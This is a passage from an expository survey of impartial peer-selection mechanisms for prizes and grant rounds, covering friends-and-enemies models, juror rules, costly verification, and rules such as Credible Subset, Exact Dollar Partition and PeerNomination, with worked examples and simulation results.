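The enemies' rule also cannot be efficient in a balanced network. It can be efficient only if people who share an enemy are enemies themselves, and in a balanced network they are friends. The rule can be efficient in an unbalanced network, such as a field of four applicants who are all enemies of one another.

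The evidence that real networks are balanced is mixed. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that the evidence is strongest for groups of three and weakest for whole networks, but the theorem needs balance across the whole network. The results depend heavily on the random networks that researchers use for comparison. *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance* (Hao and Kovács, 2024) used a method that preserves who is connected to whom and how many friends and enemies each person tends to have, and found strong balance among groups of three and four people in most social networks.

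Bloch and colleagues' first requirement is stricter than the usual definition of balance, which applies only to closed loops of relationships. If Ana and Ben are friends, Ben and Chloe are friends, and Ana has never met Chloe, the usual definition allows it because there is no closed loop. The first requirement does not, because Ana and Chloe would have to be friends. Chains like this are probably common in research.

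If the network is unbalanced, the organiser can still check directly whether every two candidates share an impartial, someone who is neither a friend nor an enemy of either. This condition is often easy to meet in a large round. With 100 applicants, it always holds if nobody has more than 48 friends and enemies in total, because any two applicants then have at most 96 between them, which leaves at least two of the other 98 people impartial.

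### Why the limit of one half does not apply

Here a rule can always find a deserving winner, whereas in the nomination model no impartial rule can guarantee a winner with more than half as many nominations as the leader. The results differ because votes themselves are the measure of merit in the nomination model. If Ben is the only person who nominates Ana and he withdraws his vote, she has no merit left, and nobody else can replace that vote.

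In the friends-and-enemies model, everyone knows whether Ana deserves to win. Ben's report is evidence of that fact but doesn't affect it, so if the organiser can't trust him, she can ask Chloe and get the same answer.

The impartials' rule does not exceed the limit for nominations. Suppose a group of impartials treats each nomination as a "yes" and each missing nomination as a "no". If Ana and Ben nominate each other and nobody else nominates anyone, everyone has at least one "no" and the organiser withholds the prize. The rule therefore guarantees no fixed fraction of the leader's nominations. It can still be efficient because efficiency is judged only on honest reports, and honest people who know the same facts never disagree.

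### When one voter makes a mistake

Real reviewers disagree even when they are honest, and under this rule a single mistaken "no" eliminates a candidate. If 20 impartials vote on a deserving candidate and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of error, she survives with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

| Impartials who vote on her | She survives if each errs 1% of the time | She survives if each errs 5% of the time |
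|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |

If only one of 21 impartials deserves the prize, the organiser withholds it nearly two-thirds of the time. If three deserve it, one of them wins about 72 per cent of the time. An undeserving candidate almost never wins, because all 20 voters would have to make the same mistake. Under the rules that use friends or enemies, a mistaken "no" may instead give the prize to agent k, who may not deserve it.

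A secret enemy can do the same damage on purpose. If the organiser wrongly records one of Ana's enemies as an impartial, that enemy can eliminate her single-handedly.

Replacing unanimity with a majority vote would tolerate more mistakes, but the chances of winning might then add up to more than 1. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev are all impartials. Ana and Ben vote for each other, Chloe votes for both of them, and Dev votes for neither, so Ana and Ben each have a majority of two votes to one. But the calculation of Ana's chance leaves out her own vote on Ben, so he has one vote for and one against and does not pass in that calculation. That makes Ana certain to win, and the same reasoning makes Ben certain to win too.

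A safer remedy is to count fewer votes. The organiser can choose three of the 21 impartials in advance as voters and ignore everyone else's reports. Any two candidates still share at least one voter, so the rule remains efficient, and the arguments for honesty and for a total chance of at most 1 still hold. With a 5 per cent error rate, a deserving candidate who is not a voter now survives 86 per cent of the time. An undeserving one survives about one time in 8,000, or one in 400 if she is herself a voter, because only two others then vote on her. But the result depends on just three people, so an undisclosed friendship among them matters more.

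### Jurors with favourites and enemies

Before Bloch and colleagues, economists had studied juries whose members know who deserves to win but favour particular candidates. *The Scholarship Assignment Problem* (Amorós, Corchón and Moreno, 2002) describes professors who must rank students for scholarships. Each professor wants his own student to come first and the others to follow in their true order. With three students, no rule can guarantee the true ranking and also give each professor a strategy that is best whatever the others do. But with three or more students, some rule produces the true ranking in every equilibrium.

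The jurors need not represent the candidates. Amorós (2009), in *Picking the Winners*, calls a juror fair to two contestants if she prefers the deserving one whenever only one of them deserves to win. He proved that the organiser must know at least one fair juror for every pair of contestants, whatever one assumes about how jurors choose their reports. Otherwise each juror's preferences might be the same whichever of the two deserved to win, and their reports could not reveal which one did. With at least three jurors, this condition is also enough for some rule to select the deserving winners in every equilibrium.

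For a rule to work in dominant strategies, however, the organiser must know a juror who is fair to all the contestants. She can then let that juror alone choose the winner. This seems to conflict with the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, who are all impartials of one another. Each wants to win, so none of them is fair to all the contestants, yet the impartials' rule is efficient and DSIC.

The main reason is that Amorós requires somebody to win. Suppose Ana names Ben, Ben names Chloe and Chloe names Ana. If Ana had named Chloe instead, Chloe would have had to win, because both her rivals would have named her. Ana therefore cannot win by naming Ben, because she could then gain by lying when Chloe deserved the prize. The same argument excludes Ben and Chloe, so nobody can win. Under Bloch and colleagues' rule, the organiser withholds the prize in this case.

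They also need to assume that people are as content with no winner as with an impartial one. Suppose Chloe deserves to win, but Ben has falsely named Ana and Chloe has named Ben. If Ana votes honestly for Chloe, nobody wins, but if she votes for Ben, he wins. She therefore has a reason to lie if she would rather see Ben win than nobody.

In *Eliciting the deserving winner in the presence of enemies*, Amorós (2025) lets each candidate serve on the jury and have at most one enemy. The enmity need not be mutual. Each candidate prefers the deserving winner, except where she or her enemy is concerned. For every two candidates, the organiser again needs a third person who is not an enemy of either.

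The pattern of enmities matters more than their number. Suppose there are four reviewers. If Ana is hostile to Ben, Ben to Chloe, Chloe to Ana, and Dev to nobody, every pair has a third person who can judge both fairly. If the only enmities are Ana's towards Dev and Ben's towards Chloe, no third person can judge both Chloe and Dev fairly.

When the condition holds, Amorós has a rule in which the candidates take turns to name a winner:

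1. If a candidate names herself, the turn passes to the next person.
2. If she names her enemy, the enemy wins. If she has no enemy, anyone else she names wins.
3. If she has an enemy but names a different person, someone who is fair to both chooses between that person and her enemy.
4. If the turn reaches the last candidate, whoever he names wins.

Suppose the three enmities are those in the first pattern, the reviewers speak in the order Chloe, Dev, Ben, Ana, and Ana deserves to win. Chloe wants to stop her enemy Ana from winning. If she names Ben, Dev chooses between Ben and Ana and picks Ana. If she names Dev, Ben chooses between Dev and Ana and also picks Ana. If she names herself, the turn passes to Dev. He would like to win, but he knows that if he passes, Ben will make sure Ana wins, so he names Ana himself.

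The order matters because if Ana and Ben swapped places, Dev might win even though Ana deserved to. The rule also relies on each person correctly predicting what everyone after her will do, which a DSIC rule doesn't require. Amorós showed that in this model no rule works in dominant strategies for three people, but left open whether one could work for more.

An organiser may know only some of the jurors' biases. Amorós (2019), in *Choosing the winner of a competition using natural mechanisms*, studied rules in which each juror names a winner and naming the deserving one is always an equilibrium. His results suggest that knowing the jurors' friends may help the organiser more than knowing their enemies.

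## What if the organiser does not know who is friend or rival?

Each efficient rule for agents with friends and enemies requires the organiser to know part of the relationship network in advance. If she knows none of it, she can ask people to declare their friends and enemies and name the deserving candidates, but a single rule must then work for every possible network. Bloch and colleagues proved that with four or more agents, no such rule is both DSIC and efficient.

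### Why no single rule works for every network

For four agents, the proof compares two situations.

| | Deserves to win | Enemies | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | only Ana | Ana and Ben | impartials |
| Situation 2 | only Dev | Chloe and Dev | impartials |

In both situations, for every two agents, there is a third who is impartial between them, so an organiser who knew the network could always choose the right winner. Suppose some rule let the organiser do this without knowing the network.

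If everyone is honest in situation 1, Ana must be certain to win. Now replace two reports, one at a time, with what the same person would honestly say in situation 2:

1. Ana says that only Dev deserves to win and that she has no enemies. Under a DSIC rule she can't change her own chance, so she is still certain to win.
2. Ben says the same. In situation 1 Ana is his enemy, and a DSIC rule can't let him reduce her chance by lying. She is still certain to win.

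If everyone is honest in situation 2, Dev must be certain to win. This time, replace Dev's and Chloe's reports with what they would honestly say in situation 1:

1. Dev says that only Ana deserves to win and that he has no enemies. He can't change his own chance, so he is still certain to win.
2. Chloe says the same. In situation 2 Dev is her enemy, so her lie can't reduce his chance.

Both sequences end with the same four reports, in which Ana and Ben name Dev, while Chloe and Dev name Ana. Given these reports, the rule would have to make both Ana and Dev certain to win a single prize, which is impossible. In larger groups, the proof makes all but two agents enemies of one another in situation 1 and changes their reports in the same way.

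Comparing people's declarations would not help the organiser here, because in the final set of reports all four say they have no friends or enemies. Bloch and colleagues note that if Ana calls Ben a friend and Ben doesn't confirm it, one of them must be lying, but people can also coordinate their lies.

The same steps also limit any DSIC rule. If the rule chooses the deserving agent with probability at least α in both situations, Ana and Dev must each win with probability at least α when the reports collide. Only one of them can win, so α can be at most 1/2.

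### Two fallback rules

The organiser can always draw the winner at random, which picks a deserving agent with probability q if each agent independently deserves the prize with probability q. Bloch and colleagues improve on this by adapting two standard rules from the theory of voting by lottery, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard developed in 1977. According to *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024), Gibbard's results ended early hopes that randomness would do much to prevent dishonest voting.

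**Random dictatorship** normally draws one voter and gives her whatever she likes best. Here everyone would choose herself, so that would amount to a blind draw. Bloch and colleagues therefore bar the person drawn from winning. The prize goes to a random member of the first of these groups that has any members:

1. her deserving friends
2. her other friends
3. deserving impartials
4. other impartials
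5. her deserving enemies
6. her other enemies

Ana's report matters only if the organiser draws her, and the rule then gives the prize to the kind of person she would have chosen, so she never gains by lying. The list must put undeserving friends before deserving impartials, because otherwise Ana would say that her undeserving friends were deserving. As a result, the rule sometimes rewards an undeserving friend over a deserving impartial.

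**The duples rule** draws two candidates and lets everyone else vote between them. The organiser works out each vote from the voter's report, using the same six groups. Ana supports whichever candidate is in the higher group and abstains if both are in the same one. So she backs a friend against an impartial regardless of merit, but the deserving candidate if both are friends. The majority wins, and a coin toss settles ties. No voter can win the contest she votes in, and with only two options, she can't gain by voting against the one she prefers.

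### Which rule picks better winners?

Under random dictatorship, a person with f friends picks a deserving winner with probability

1 − (1 − q)^f.

If she has no friends, the number of impartials replaces f. The duples rule can succeed only if at least one of the two candidates is deserving, so its success rate is at most 1 − (1 − q)². If q = 0.3, a blind draw succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the duples rule at most 51 per cent. Random dictatorship succeeds 76 per cent of the time if everyone has four friends.

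The following examples apply the two rules to 20 agents with q = 0.3.

| Relationships | Random dictatorship | Duples rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs of friends, otherwise impartials | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Four groups of five friends, otherwise impartials | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Ten friends, five friends who are their enemies, and five friends impartial to both groups | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Everyone impartial | 0.999 | 0.51 |

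Under random dictatorship, a single friendship can make a deserving winner much less likely. A dictator with no friends and 19 impartials will almost certainly find a deserving winner among them. If she has one friend, she gives that friend the prize, even though the friend deserves it only 30 per cent of the time. The duples rule is therefore better when most people have exactly one friend, but random dictatorship is at least as good when everyone has at least two.

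The duples rule is safer in the worst case if the network has structural balance, where friends of friends and enemies of enemies are friends. Bloch and colleagues proved that for n agents its success rate is then at least

q + q(1 − q) · (3n − 8) / (8(n − 1)),

which is about 0.37 for 20 agents. Random dictatorship may do no better than a blind draw, as the ten pairs show. But the duples rule does worst when one group has about half the members and can outvote the others, and random dictatorship works well there because most people have many friends.

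### Could a funder defend these rules?

A funder would struggle to defend random dictatorship. With four groups of five friends, the prize goes to an undeserving applicant about a quarter of the time, although about six of the 20 deserve it on average. An applicant's chance also depends on who likes her, so if everyone else has a friend, a newcomer with none can never win, however good her proposal. The rule looks fairer when the groups are equal in size, since everyone then has the same chance before the organiser sees the reports. But the funder would still have to tell applicants that a weak proposal from a reviewer's friend can beat a strong one from a stranger.

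The duples rule is easier to explain, because applicants vote on the final choice. But it eliminates 18 of the 20 applicants at random before anyone considers merit, and voters still favour their friends.

Both success rates also depend on people being honest when they have nothing to gain from it. The person drawn under random dictatorship likes all her friends equally. If she picks among them at random instead of working out who deserves the prize, her success rate falls to 30 per cent, the same as a blind draw.

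### Checking claims before the award

An organiser need not ask applicants about one another if she can check what they say about themselves. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study an organiser who can pay to check any applicant's true value. Each applicant knows her own value to the organiser and cares only about winning.

The best rule has a favoured applicant and a threshold. Suppose there are four applicants, each with a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a check costs 8, and Ana is the favoured applicant. If none of the others claims a value above the threshold, which is 40 here, Ana wins without a check. Otherwise the organiser checks whoever claims the most, who may be Ana, and awards that applicant the prize if the claim is true.

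Only Ana can win without passing a check, so the others can't gain by exaggerating. If their claims are all low, Ana wins whatever she says. Otherwise, she also has to pass a check to win.

The figure of 40 is the value t* that solves

E(t) = E(max{t, t*}) − c,

where t is Ana's value, c is the cost of a check and E is the average. The organiser is then indifferent between giving Ana the prize unchecked and paying for a check when the best rival claims exactly t*. If a check costs 32 instead of 8, t* rises to 80, and Ana's chance of winning unchecked rises from 6 to 51 per cent. When applicants differ, the organiser should tend to favour those who are expensive to check or whose values are high or fairly predictable.

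Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, gave a simpler proof that a threshold rule is best. They also showed that the organiser gains nothing by requiring honesty to be an applicant's best choice only on average, rather than for every possible set of values the other applicants might have.

An applicant can still help a friend or hurt an enemy by deliberately failing a check. Suppose Ben's value is 35 and his enemy Chloe honestly claims 80. Ben can't win, but he can claim 90 and fail the check. If the organiser then gives the prize to a random other applicant, Chloe will probably lose it. The organiser can prevent this by running the rule again without Ben, though she may have to make a second check.

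The main difficulty is that Ben-Porath and colleagues assume checks are perfect. A funding agency can investigate a researcher's field and progress to date, as they suggest, but it can't check a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

### Penalties after the award

The organiser may learn the winner's true value only later, once the work is done. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, assume that she can then destroy a fixed share c of what the prize is worth to a winner who lied, for example by barring her from later grants. Because the liar keeps the rest, the threat of a penalty alone doesn't make honesty worthwhile. The organiser must also give weak applicants a real chance of winning:

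chance of a weak applicant ≥ (1 − c) · chance of the strongest applicant.

Suppose again that four applicants have values between 0 and 100, and the penalty removes three quarters of the prize's worth. Under the best rule, the organiser asks each applicant whether their value is above about 67. She shortlists everyone who says yes and about 18 per cent of those who say no, then draws the winner from the shortlist. If the shortlist is empty, she draws from all four.

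A strong applicant then wins half the time on average, and an honest weak one wins one time in eight. A weak applicant who claims to be strong also wins half the time but keeps only a quarter of the prize's value, so on average she gets one eighth of that value, the same as if she had been honest.

The winner's average value is about 67, compared with 50 for a blind draw and 80 if the organiser knew the values. It stays about 67 even with a thousand applicants. With more applicants, each weak one has a smaller chance of winning, so the organiser must reduce the strong ones' chances in the same proportion. When there are too few applicants for this rule (only two in the example), the organiser instead accepts claims within a limited range and gives the prize to the applicant with the highest claim.

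Under this rule, weak applicants do exactly as well by lying as by telling the truth, so even a small grudge could lead one to lie. If Ana is weak and wants to keep Ben from winning, she will claim to be strong. The organiser can make honesty strictly better by slightly raising weak applicants' chances of winning, though this slightly lowers the expected quality of the winner.

### Outside referees

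If referees have no ties to the candidates, the organiser can ignore everything the candidates say. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2023), in *Selecting a Winner with External Referees*, suppose that each candidate is suitable with probability 1/2 and that a referee judges each one correctly with probability r. The organiser draws the winner from the candidates with the best referee reports. With n candidates, she picks a suitable one with probability

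r − (2r − 1) / 2ⁿ.

For ten candidates and referees who are right 80 per cent of the time, this is almost exactly 80 per cent. With the same share of suitable candidates, the duples rule succeeds at most 75 per cent of the time. Random dictatorship succeeds 75 per cent of the time if everyone has two friends, and 88 per cent if everyone has three. Fairly good referees can therefore beat the duples rule, even though the model for the duples rule assumes that candidates judge one another perfectly.

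The organiser can do slightly better by also asking the candidates about themselves, if she accepts a weaker condition than DSIC, under which honesty need only be best on average when the others are honest. She still draws up a shortlist from the referees' reports, but uses the candidates' own reports to break ties.

Suppose two candidates each judge themselves correctly 90 per cent of the time. If both have good referee reports and only one says she is suitable, that one wins. If both have bad reports, the one who says she is suitable wins only 32 per cent of the time. An unsuitable candidate is more likely to have a bad report, so this deters her from claiming to be suitable. The success rate rises from 65 to 67 per cent. With ten candidates, the gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the referees almost never give all of them bad reports.

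Asking candidates about one another works less well than asking them about themselves. Self-reports are at least as useful as equally accurate peer reports, and with only two candidates, peer reports add nothing to what the referees say.

Outside information can also reduce the cost of checks. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2023), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, study whether an organiser should accept a single applicant. She accepts if the outside evidence is good enough. Otherwise she rejects the applicant unless they appeal, and she checks every appeal. Only applicants whose value justifies the cost of the check can win an appeal, so others have no reason to try.

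Kattwinkel and Knoepfle proved that, under the best rule, the organiser loses nothing by showing the applicant the evidence. In their example, a judge can check defendants' pleas. If the rates at which the judge acquits guilty and innocent defendants are fixed, keeping the evidence secret can halve the checking needed. But the judge can save just as much checking with the evidence disclosed, by acquitting more guilty defendants when the evidence favours them and fewer when it counts against them. The rule is for a single applicant, so it suits a scheme that funds everyone above a fixed standard better than a contest for one prize.

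### What declarations and co-authorship reveal

Most organisers know something about the network from conflict-of-interest forms or publication records. The forms are hard to use because declaring a tie can change who wins. Suppose the organiser counts only the votes of people declared impartial, each of whom can eliminate a candidate. If one person's word is enough to establish that two people are enemies, a weak candidate can declare everyone her enemy, so that no vote against her counts. In a field of four, this raises her chance of winning from 0 to 1/4. If both people must confirm that they are enemies, a secret enemy can deny it and keep the power to eliminate her.

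Co-authorship is harder to manipulate because it is on record, but it shows only that two people once worked together. They may be close friends or may have fallen out since. Rivalry is the tie most likely to stay hidden. Two researchers racing towards the same result may share no paper, employer or adviser, and neither has much reason to declare the rivalry if she would lose a vote by doing so.

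An organiser can check for some conflicts of interest without knowing who is friend or rival. *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information* (Niemeyer and Preusser, 2024) proposes ranking candidates by their peers' reports and drawing a winner from those above a cut-off. The organiser then awards the prize only if the winner would have been above the cut-off whatever she had said about the others. This removes the incentive to mark competitors down to improve one's own chances, but it doesn't stop a friend from giving a candidate an undeserved high mark.

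The organiser doesn't need to know the whole network. If she misses a real tie, somebody may have a reason to lie, but if she wrongly treats two people who are impartial towards each other as friends or enemies, she only loses their votes on each other. She can therefore exclude anyone who might plausibly have a tie to a candidate from voting on that candidate, including people who work on the same problem. In a large round, any two applicants will usually still share someone whose vote she can count, but in a small field this rule may exclude the people who know a candidate's work best.

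It is also enough for the organiser to know that three particular applicants are impartial towards everyone, because she can then count only their votes. Amorós similarly notes that, in his model, three candidates without enemies guarantee a fair judge for every pair of candidates, but his sequential rule also requires the organiser to know who everyone else's enemies are.

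## How are several winners chosen when each reviewer reads only a few entries?

Grant rounds and large classes differ from the contests discussed so far because they have several winners and nobody has time to read every entry. Each of n authors reviews m of the other entries, each entry has m reviewers, and the organiser chooses k winners. The three best-known impartial rules for this setting assume that authors care only about their own success, so the rules don't protect against reviews biased by friendships or grudges.

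In theory, an impartial rule sacrifices less quality as the number of winners, k, grows. When people can nominate anyone and the organiser has a prediction of the top k, a rule by Cembrano and colleagues guarantees nearly all of the highest possible nomination total for large k if the prediction is right, and about 63 per cent if it is wrong. But a reviewer who reads only seven of 130 proposals can't nominate just anyone, so research on this setting uses a more modest benchmark, the plain average, which selects the k entries with the best average scores. The benchmark assumes honest reviews, although selecting winners this way gives reviewers a reason to lie.

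### Twelve entries and three places

Suppose 12 authors compete for three winning places, and each ranks four of the other entries. The entries are numbered from best to worst, and every reviewer ranks honestly and correctly. Each reviewer gives four points to her top entry, three to the second, two to the third and one to the fourth, a system known as Borda scoring. The organiser has divided the authors into three groups, and nobody reads an entry from her own group.

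| Entry | Group | Its author's ranking of four others | Points received | First places received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3, 6, 9, 10 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | A | 3, 8, 9, 12 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | B | 1, 2, 6, 12 | 14 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 6, 7, 10, 11 | 13 | 2 |
| 5 | A | 7, 8, 11, 12 | 11 | 0 |
| 6 | C | 1, 3, 4, 11 | 11 | 1 |
| 7 | B | 1, 2, 8, 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 8 | C | 1, 4, 7, 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | B | 4, 5, 6, 12 | 6 | 0 |
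| 10 | C | 2, 3, 5, 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 11 | B | 4, 5, 8, 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 | C | 2, 5, 7, 9 | 4 | 0 |

The plain average correctly selects entries 1, 2 and 3. By luck, nobody could have gained by lying. Author 4's entry is only a point behind entry 3, but she didn't review entry 3. If she had, she could have ranked it last and taken its place.

### Including everyone who could have won by lying

Credible Subset, a rule that Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Impartial Peer Review*, makes such a lie pointless by treating its author as if she had already told it:

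1. Find the k entries with the most points.
2. Add every entry whose author could have reached the top k by changing her own reviews. Call the whole list S.
3. With probability |S|/(k + m), draw k winners at random from S. Otherwise, select nobody.

An author is on the list if any report she might send would put her in the top k, so the report she actually sends makes no difference. Once she is on it, her chance of winning is

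|S|/(k + m) · k/|S| = k/(k + m),

which doesn't depend on the length of the list. The list never has more than k + m entries, because an author can only overtake others by marking them down, and she reviews only m.

Step 3 is impartial because it can end with nobody selected. If the organiser always drew k winners from the list, an author could improve her own odds by writing reviews that keep someone else off it.

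In the example, nobody could have gained a place by lying, so the list contains only entries 1, 2 and 3. The organiser selects all three with probability 3/7 and nobody with probability 4/7. The rule is therefore most likely to leave the places empty when the result is clearest. With 30 places and nine reviews each, it can still select nobody up to 23 per cent of the time.

Kurokawa and colleagues prove that the winners' expected total score is at least k/(k + m) of what the plain average would achieve with honest reviews. This bound is 43 per cent in the example and about 98 per cent for the 2013 conference of IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence meeting that accepted 413 papers with fewer than ten reviews per reviewer.

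No impartial rule can always match the plain average's score. Suppose k is at most m, and only Ana receives any points, all of them tiny. A rule that selects her with probability p achieves only the fraction p of the plain average's score. Now suppose Ana gives a full point to every entry she reads, so that k of them deserve to win ahead of her. An impartial rule must still select her with probability p, and whenever it does, it wastes one of the k places. The fraction it can guarantee is therefore at most the smaller of p and 1 − p/k, which is never more than k/(k + 1). Kurokawa and colleagues also show that if k = m² and the number of entries is very large, no impartial rule can do noticeably better than k/(k + m).

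An organiser can avoid empty rounds by sometimes awarding fewer places. In the example, she could award one place five times in seven and two places otherwise, drawing from the three listed entries. Each entry would still win with probability 3/7. Kurokawa and colleagues suggest that in practice organisers might draw k winners from the list every time, since the remaining incentive to lie would be weak. That seems reasonable for a funder with many places, but the rule would no longer be impartial.

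### Why fixed quotas waste places

A partition rule can also select several winners. The simplest version gives each group a fixed quota, one place in the example, and fills it using reviews from outside the group. This selects entries 1, 3 and 6. Entry 2 loses to entry 6 only because entry 2 is in the same group as entry 1.

Such clustering is common. If the organiser divides 12 entries at random into three groups of four, the best three land in three different groups only 29 per cent of the time. Otherwise, fixed quotas leave out at least one of them, however good the reviewers are.

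Aziz and colleagues give a starker example with 18 entries, six places and three groups. Everyone agrees that the first group has four of the best six entries and the second has the other two. A fixed quota of two places per group leaves out two of the best six and admits two entries from the third group that received no points.

### Letting outsiders decide each group's share

Aziz and colleagues' own rule, Exact Dollar Partition, lets the quotas depend on the reviews. Its name comes from the problem of dividing a dollar among partners, because each reviewer in effect has one dollar to distribute:

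1. Put the authors into groups, and have each review m entries from other groups.
2. Scale each reviewer's scores so that they add up to 1.
3. Give each group a share of the k places equal to its entries' share of all the points.
4. Round each group's share up or down by a lottery that always fills exactly k places and gives each group its exact share on average.
5. In each group, select the entries with the most points.

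In the example, groups A, B and C receive 54, 36 and 30 of the 120 points. Their shares of the three places are 1.35, 0.9 and 0.75, and the lottery has three possible results.

| Places for A, B and C | Chance | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 65% | 1, 3, 6 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 25% | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 10% | 1, 2, 6 |

On average, the rule selects 2.25 of the best three entries, compared with two under fixed quotas. The improvement is small because ranking limits how far the shares can move. Each outsider reads two entries from group A and must give them between three and seven of her ten points, so the group's share is always between 0.6 and 1.4. Even if the best three entries were all in group A, at most two could win. Reviewers who can divide their points freely can shift the shares much further, as in the example with 18 entries.

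The rule is impartial because an author's points all go to other groups and always add up to the same total. She therefore can't change her own group's share, its chance of being rounded up, or her position within the group. She can move points between the other groups, but that only affects which of them gets more places. The same is true when several members of one group act together.

Without the scaling in step 2, a reviewer could improve her own entry's chance by withholding points. If the organiser used raw scores and author 2 gave no points to anyone, the total would fall from 120 to 110, and group A's share would rise from 1.35 to 1.47. Entry 2 wins whenever group A gets a second place, so its chance of winning would rise from 35 to 47 per cent. Exact Dollar Partition treats a reviewer who gives everyone zero as having divided her points equally.

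Scaling does not guarantee impartiality, which also depends on how the organiser uses the shares. She might hold a lottery in which each person's chance is their share of the points, and draw until she has k different winners. This is impartial for one winner but not for two. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compete for two places, and each divides one point between the other two. If they all split it evenly, each has a 67 per cent chance of a place. If Chloe instead gives her whole point to Ana, Ana's chance of winning the first draw rises from a third to a half. When Ana wins it, her half of the tickets is removed from the second draw. Chloe's chance of a place rises to 73 per cent. Aziz and colleagues point out that running a one-winner rule repeatedly generally destroys its impartiality for the same reason.

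The lottery in step 4 is also unavoidable. A member of group A can shift points between B and C without changing A's share, so impartiality requires that A's number of places depend only on A's own share. If the organiser rounded shares by a fixed formula, each group would therefore always get one place or always get two when its share was 1.5. Among three groups, at least two must be rounded the same way. If those two have shares of 1.5 and the third has none, the organiser awards either two or four places instead of three. *Strategyproof Peer Selection* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) presented an earlier version, Dollar Partition, which could select as many extra winners as there were groups.

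Exact Dollar Partition always fills exactly k places, but it gives up some accuracy to do so. One outstanding entry can attract so many points that its group gets more places than it deserves, and a weak entry in that group takes the extra place.

### Judging each entry separately

Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020), in *PeerNomination*, give up the fixed number of winners instead. If k of the n entries can win, a reviewer who reads m of them should expect about

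q = k · m / n

winners among them. Each reviewer nominates her top q entries, and an entry wins if at least half of its reviewers nominate it (more than half if m is odd).

In the example, q = 3 · 4/12 = 1, so each reviewer nominates her first choice and an entry needs two nominations. Entries 1, 2, 3 and 4 all qualify, so the rule selects the best three and one extra.

No author can affect her own result, because it depends only on what her reviewers say and on a standard that the organiser sets in advance. The rule doesn't need groups, and reviewers don't need to rank everything they read. However, it ignores most of what a full ranking would contain. For instance, it doesn't take into account that entry 3 came second in the two rankings where it did not come first, while entry 4 once came third.

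When q isn't a whole number, a reviewer's last nomination counts only some of the time. With 130 entries, 30 places and nine reviews each, q is about 2.08, so a reviewer nominates her top two entries and nominates her third with probability 0.08. Accurate reviewers would then select only about 27 entries on average, because an entry needs five nominations out of nine. Adding a "slack" of 0.13 to q raises the average to about 30.

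The organiser must choose the slack before seeing the reviews. If she raised it whenever too few entries qualified, an author could withhold nominations from others to make her raise it, and the author's own entry might then qualify.

When reviewers disagree, the rule can choose too many winners or none. Suppose three people compete for one place and each comes first in one of the two rankings she appears in. Here q is 2/3, so each wins with probability 2/3, independently of the others. All three win 30 per cent of the time, and nobody wins 4 per cent of the time. A funder with a fixed budget would need a reserve, or a plan for any leftover money.

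### What impartiality costs when everyone is honest

No theorem says how many of the truly best entries these rules find in a realistic round, so researchers simulate it. They start with a true order of all the entries and give each reviewer a slightly scrambled copy, from which she ranks the m entries assigned to her. Under the Mallows model, which produces the scrambling, the probability of a particular copy is proportional to

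ϕᵈ,

where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and ϕ measures the noise. With ϕ = 0 nobody makes mistakes, and with ϕ = 1 every order is equally likely.

Aziz and colleagues modelled their simulations on the National Science Foundation's pilot. Lev, Mattei and colleagues (2023) later added much noisier reviewers in an extended version of *PeerNomination*.

| | Aziz and colleagues | Mattei and colleagues | Lev and colleagues |
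|---|---|---|---|
| Entries (n) | 130 | 120 | 120 |
| Places (k) | 15 to 35 | 15 to 35 | 15 to 35, mainly 25 |
| Reviews each (m) | 5 to 15 | 5 to 11 | 5 to 11, mainly 9 |
| Groups | 3 to 6 | mainly 4 | 4 |
| Noise (ϕ) | 0 to 0.5 | mainly 0.5 | mixtures of 0.5 and 1, or of 0.8 and 1.2 |

With 30 places, four groups and ϕ = 0.5, Exact Dollar Partition selects about one more entry from outside the true top 30 than the plain average does, and up to two more in the worst case. Fixed quotas miss roughly one more top entry than Exact Dollar Partition on average. The gap is larger in bad draws, where Exact Dollar Partition finds up to three more of the top entries than fixed quotas do, and up to five more in the most extreme case across all settings.

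When Credible Subset selects anyone, it does about as well as the plain average, but its overall results are poor because it sometimes selects no one. More reviews per person make its results worse because they raise the chance that no one is selected.

PeerNomination finds more of the top entries than Exact Dollar Partition in most settings, and it comes close to the plain average when each reviewer reads nine entries. It does worse than Exact Dollar Partition only when each reviewer reads five, and so typically has little more than one nomination to give. On average, PeerNomination selects slightly too many entries, usually less than one extra, which could inflate its score. Mattei and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which Exact Dollar Partition selected the same number of entries each time, and PeerNomination still did better overall.

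So impartiality loses about one place in 30 under Exact Dollar Partition and less under PeerNomination. But both figures are relative to a plain average in which nobody lies. The simulations don't measure how much lying would harm the plain average, so they can't show how much an organiser gains by using an impartial rule.

### What too few reviews and bad reviewers cost

Even when reviewers are honest and make no mistakes, no selection rule finds all of the top k if each entry gets only a few reviews. Lev and colleagues give a formula for how often PeerNomination accepts an entry of a given true rank when reviewers make no mistakes. For 130 entries, 30 places, nine reviews per entry and a slack of 0.13, it implies that the rule finds about 27 of the best 30. The shortfall is mainly due to luck, because an entry near the cut-off looks weak if its reviewers also happen to read several stronger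 ones. The plain average does only slightly better under similar settings, so impartiality can't explain most of the shortfall.

In early simulations, Aziz and colleagues found that noise barely mattered until ϕ reached about 0.95. This is probably due more to the noise model than to how real reviewers behave. With ϕ = 0.5, most mistakes involve entries only a few places apart in the true order. A reviewer who reads nine of 130 entries compares 36 pairs and, on average, gets only about half of one pair wrong.

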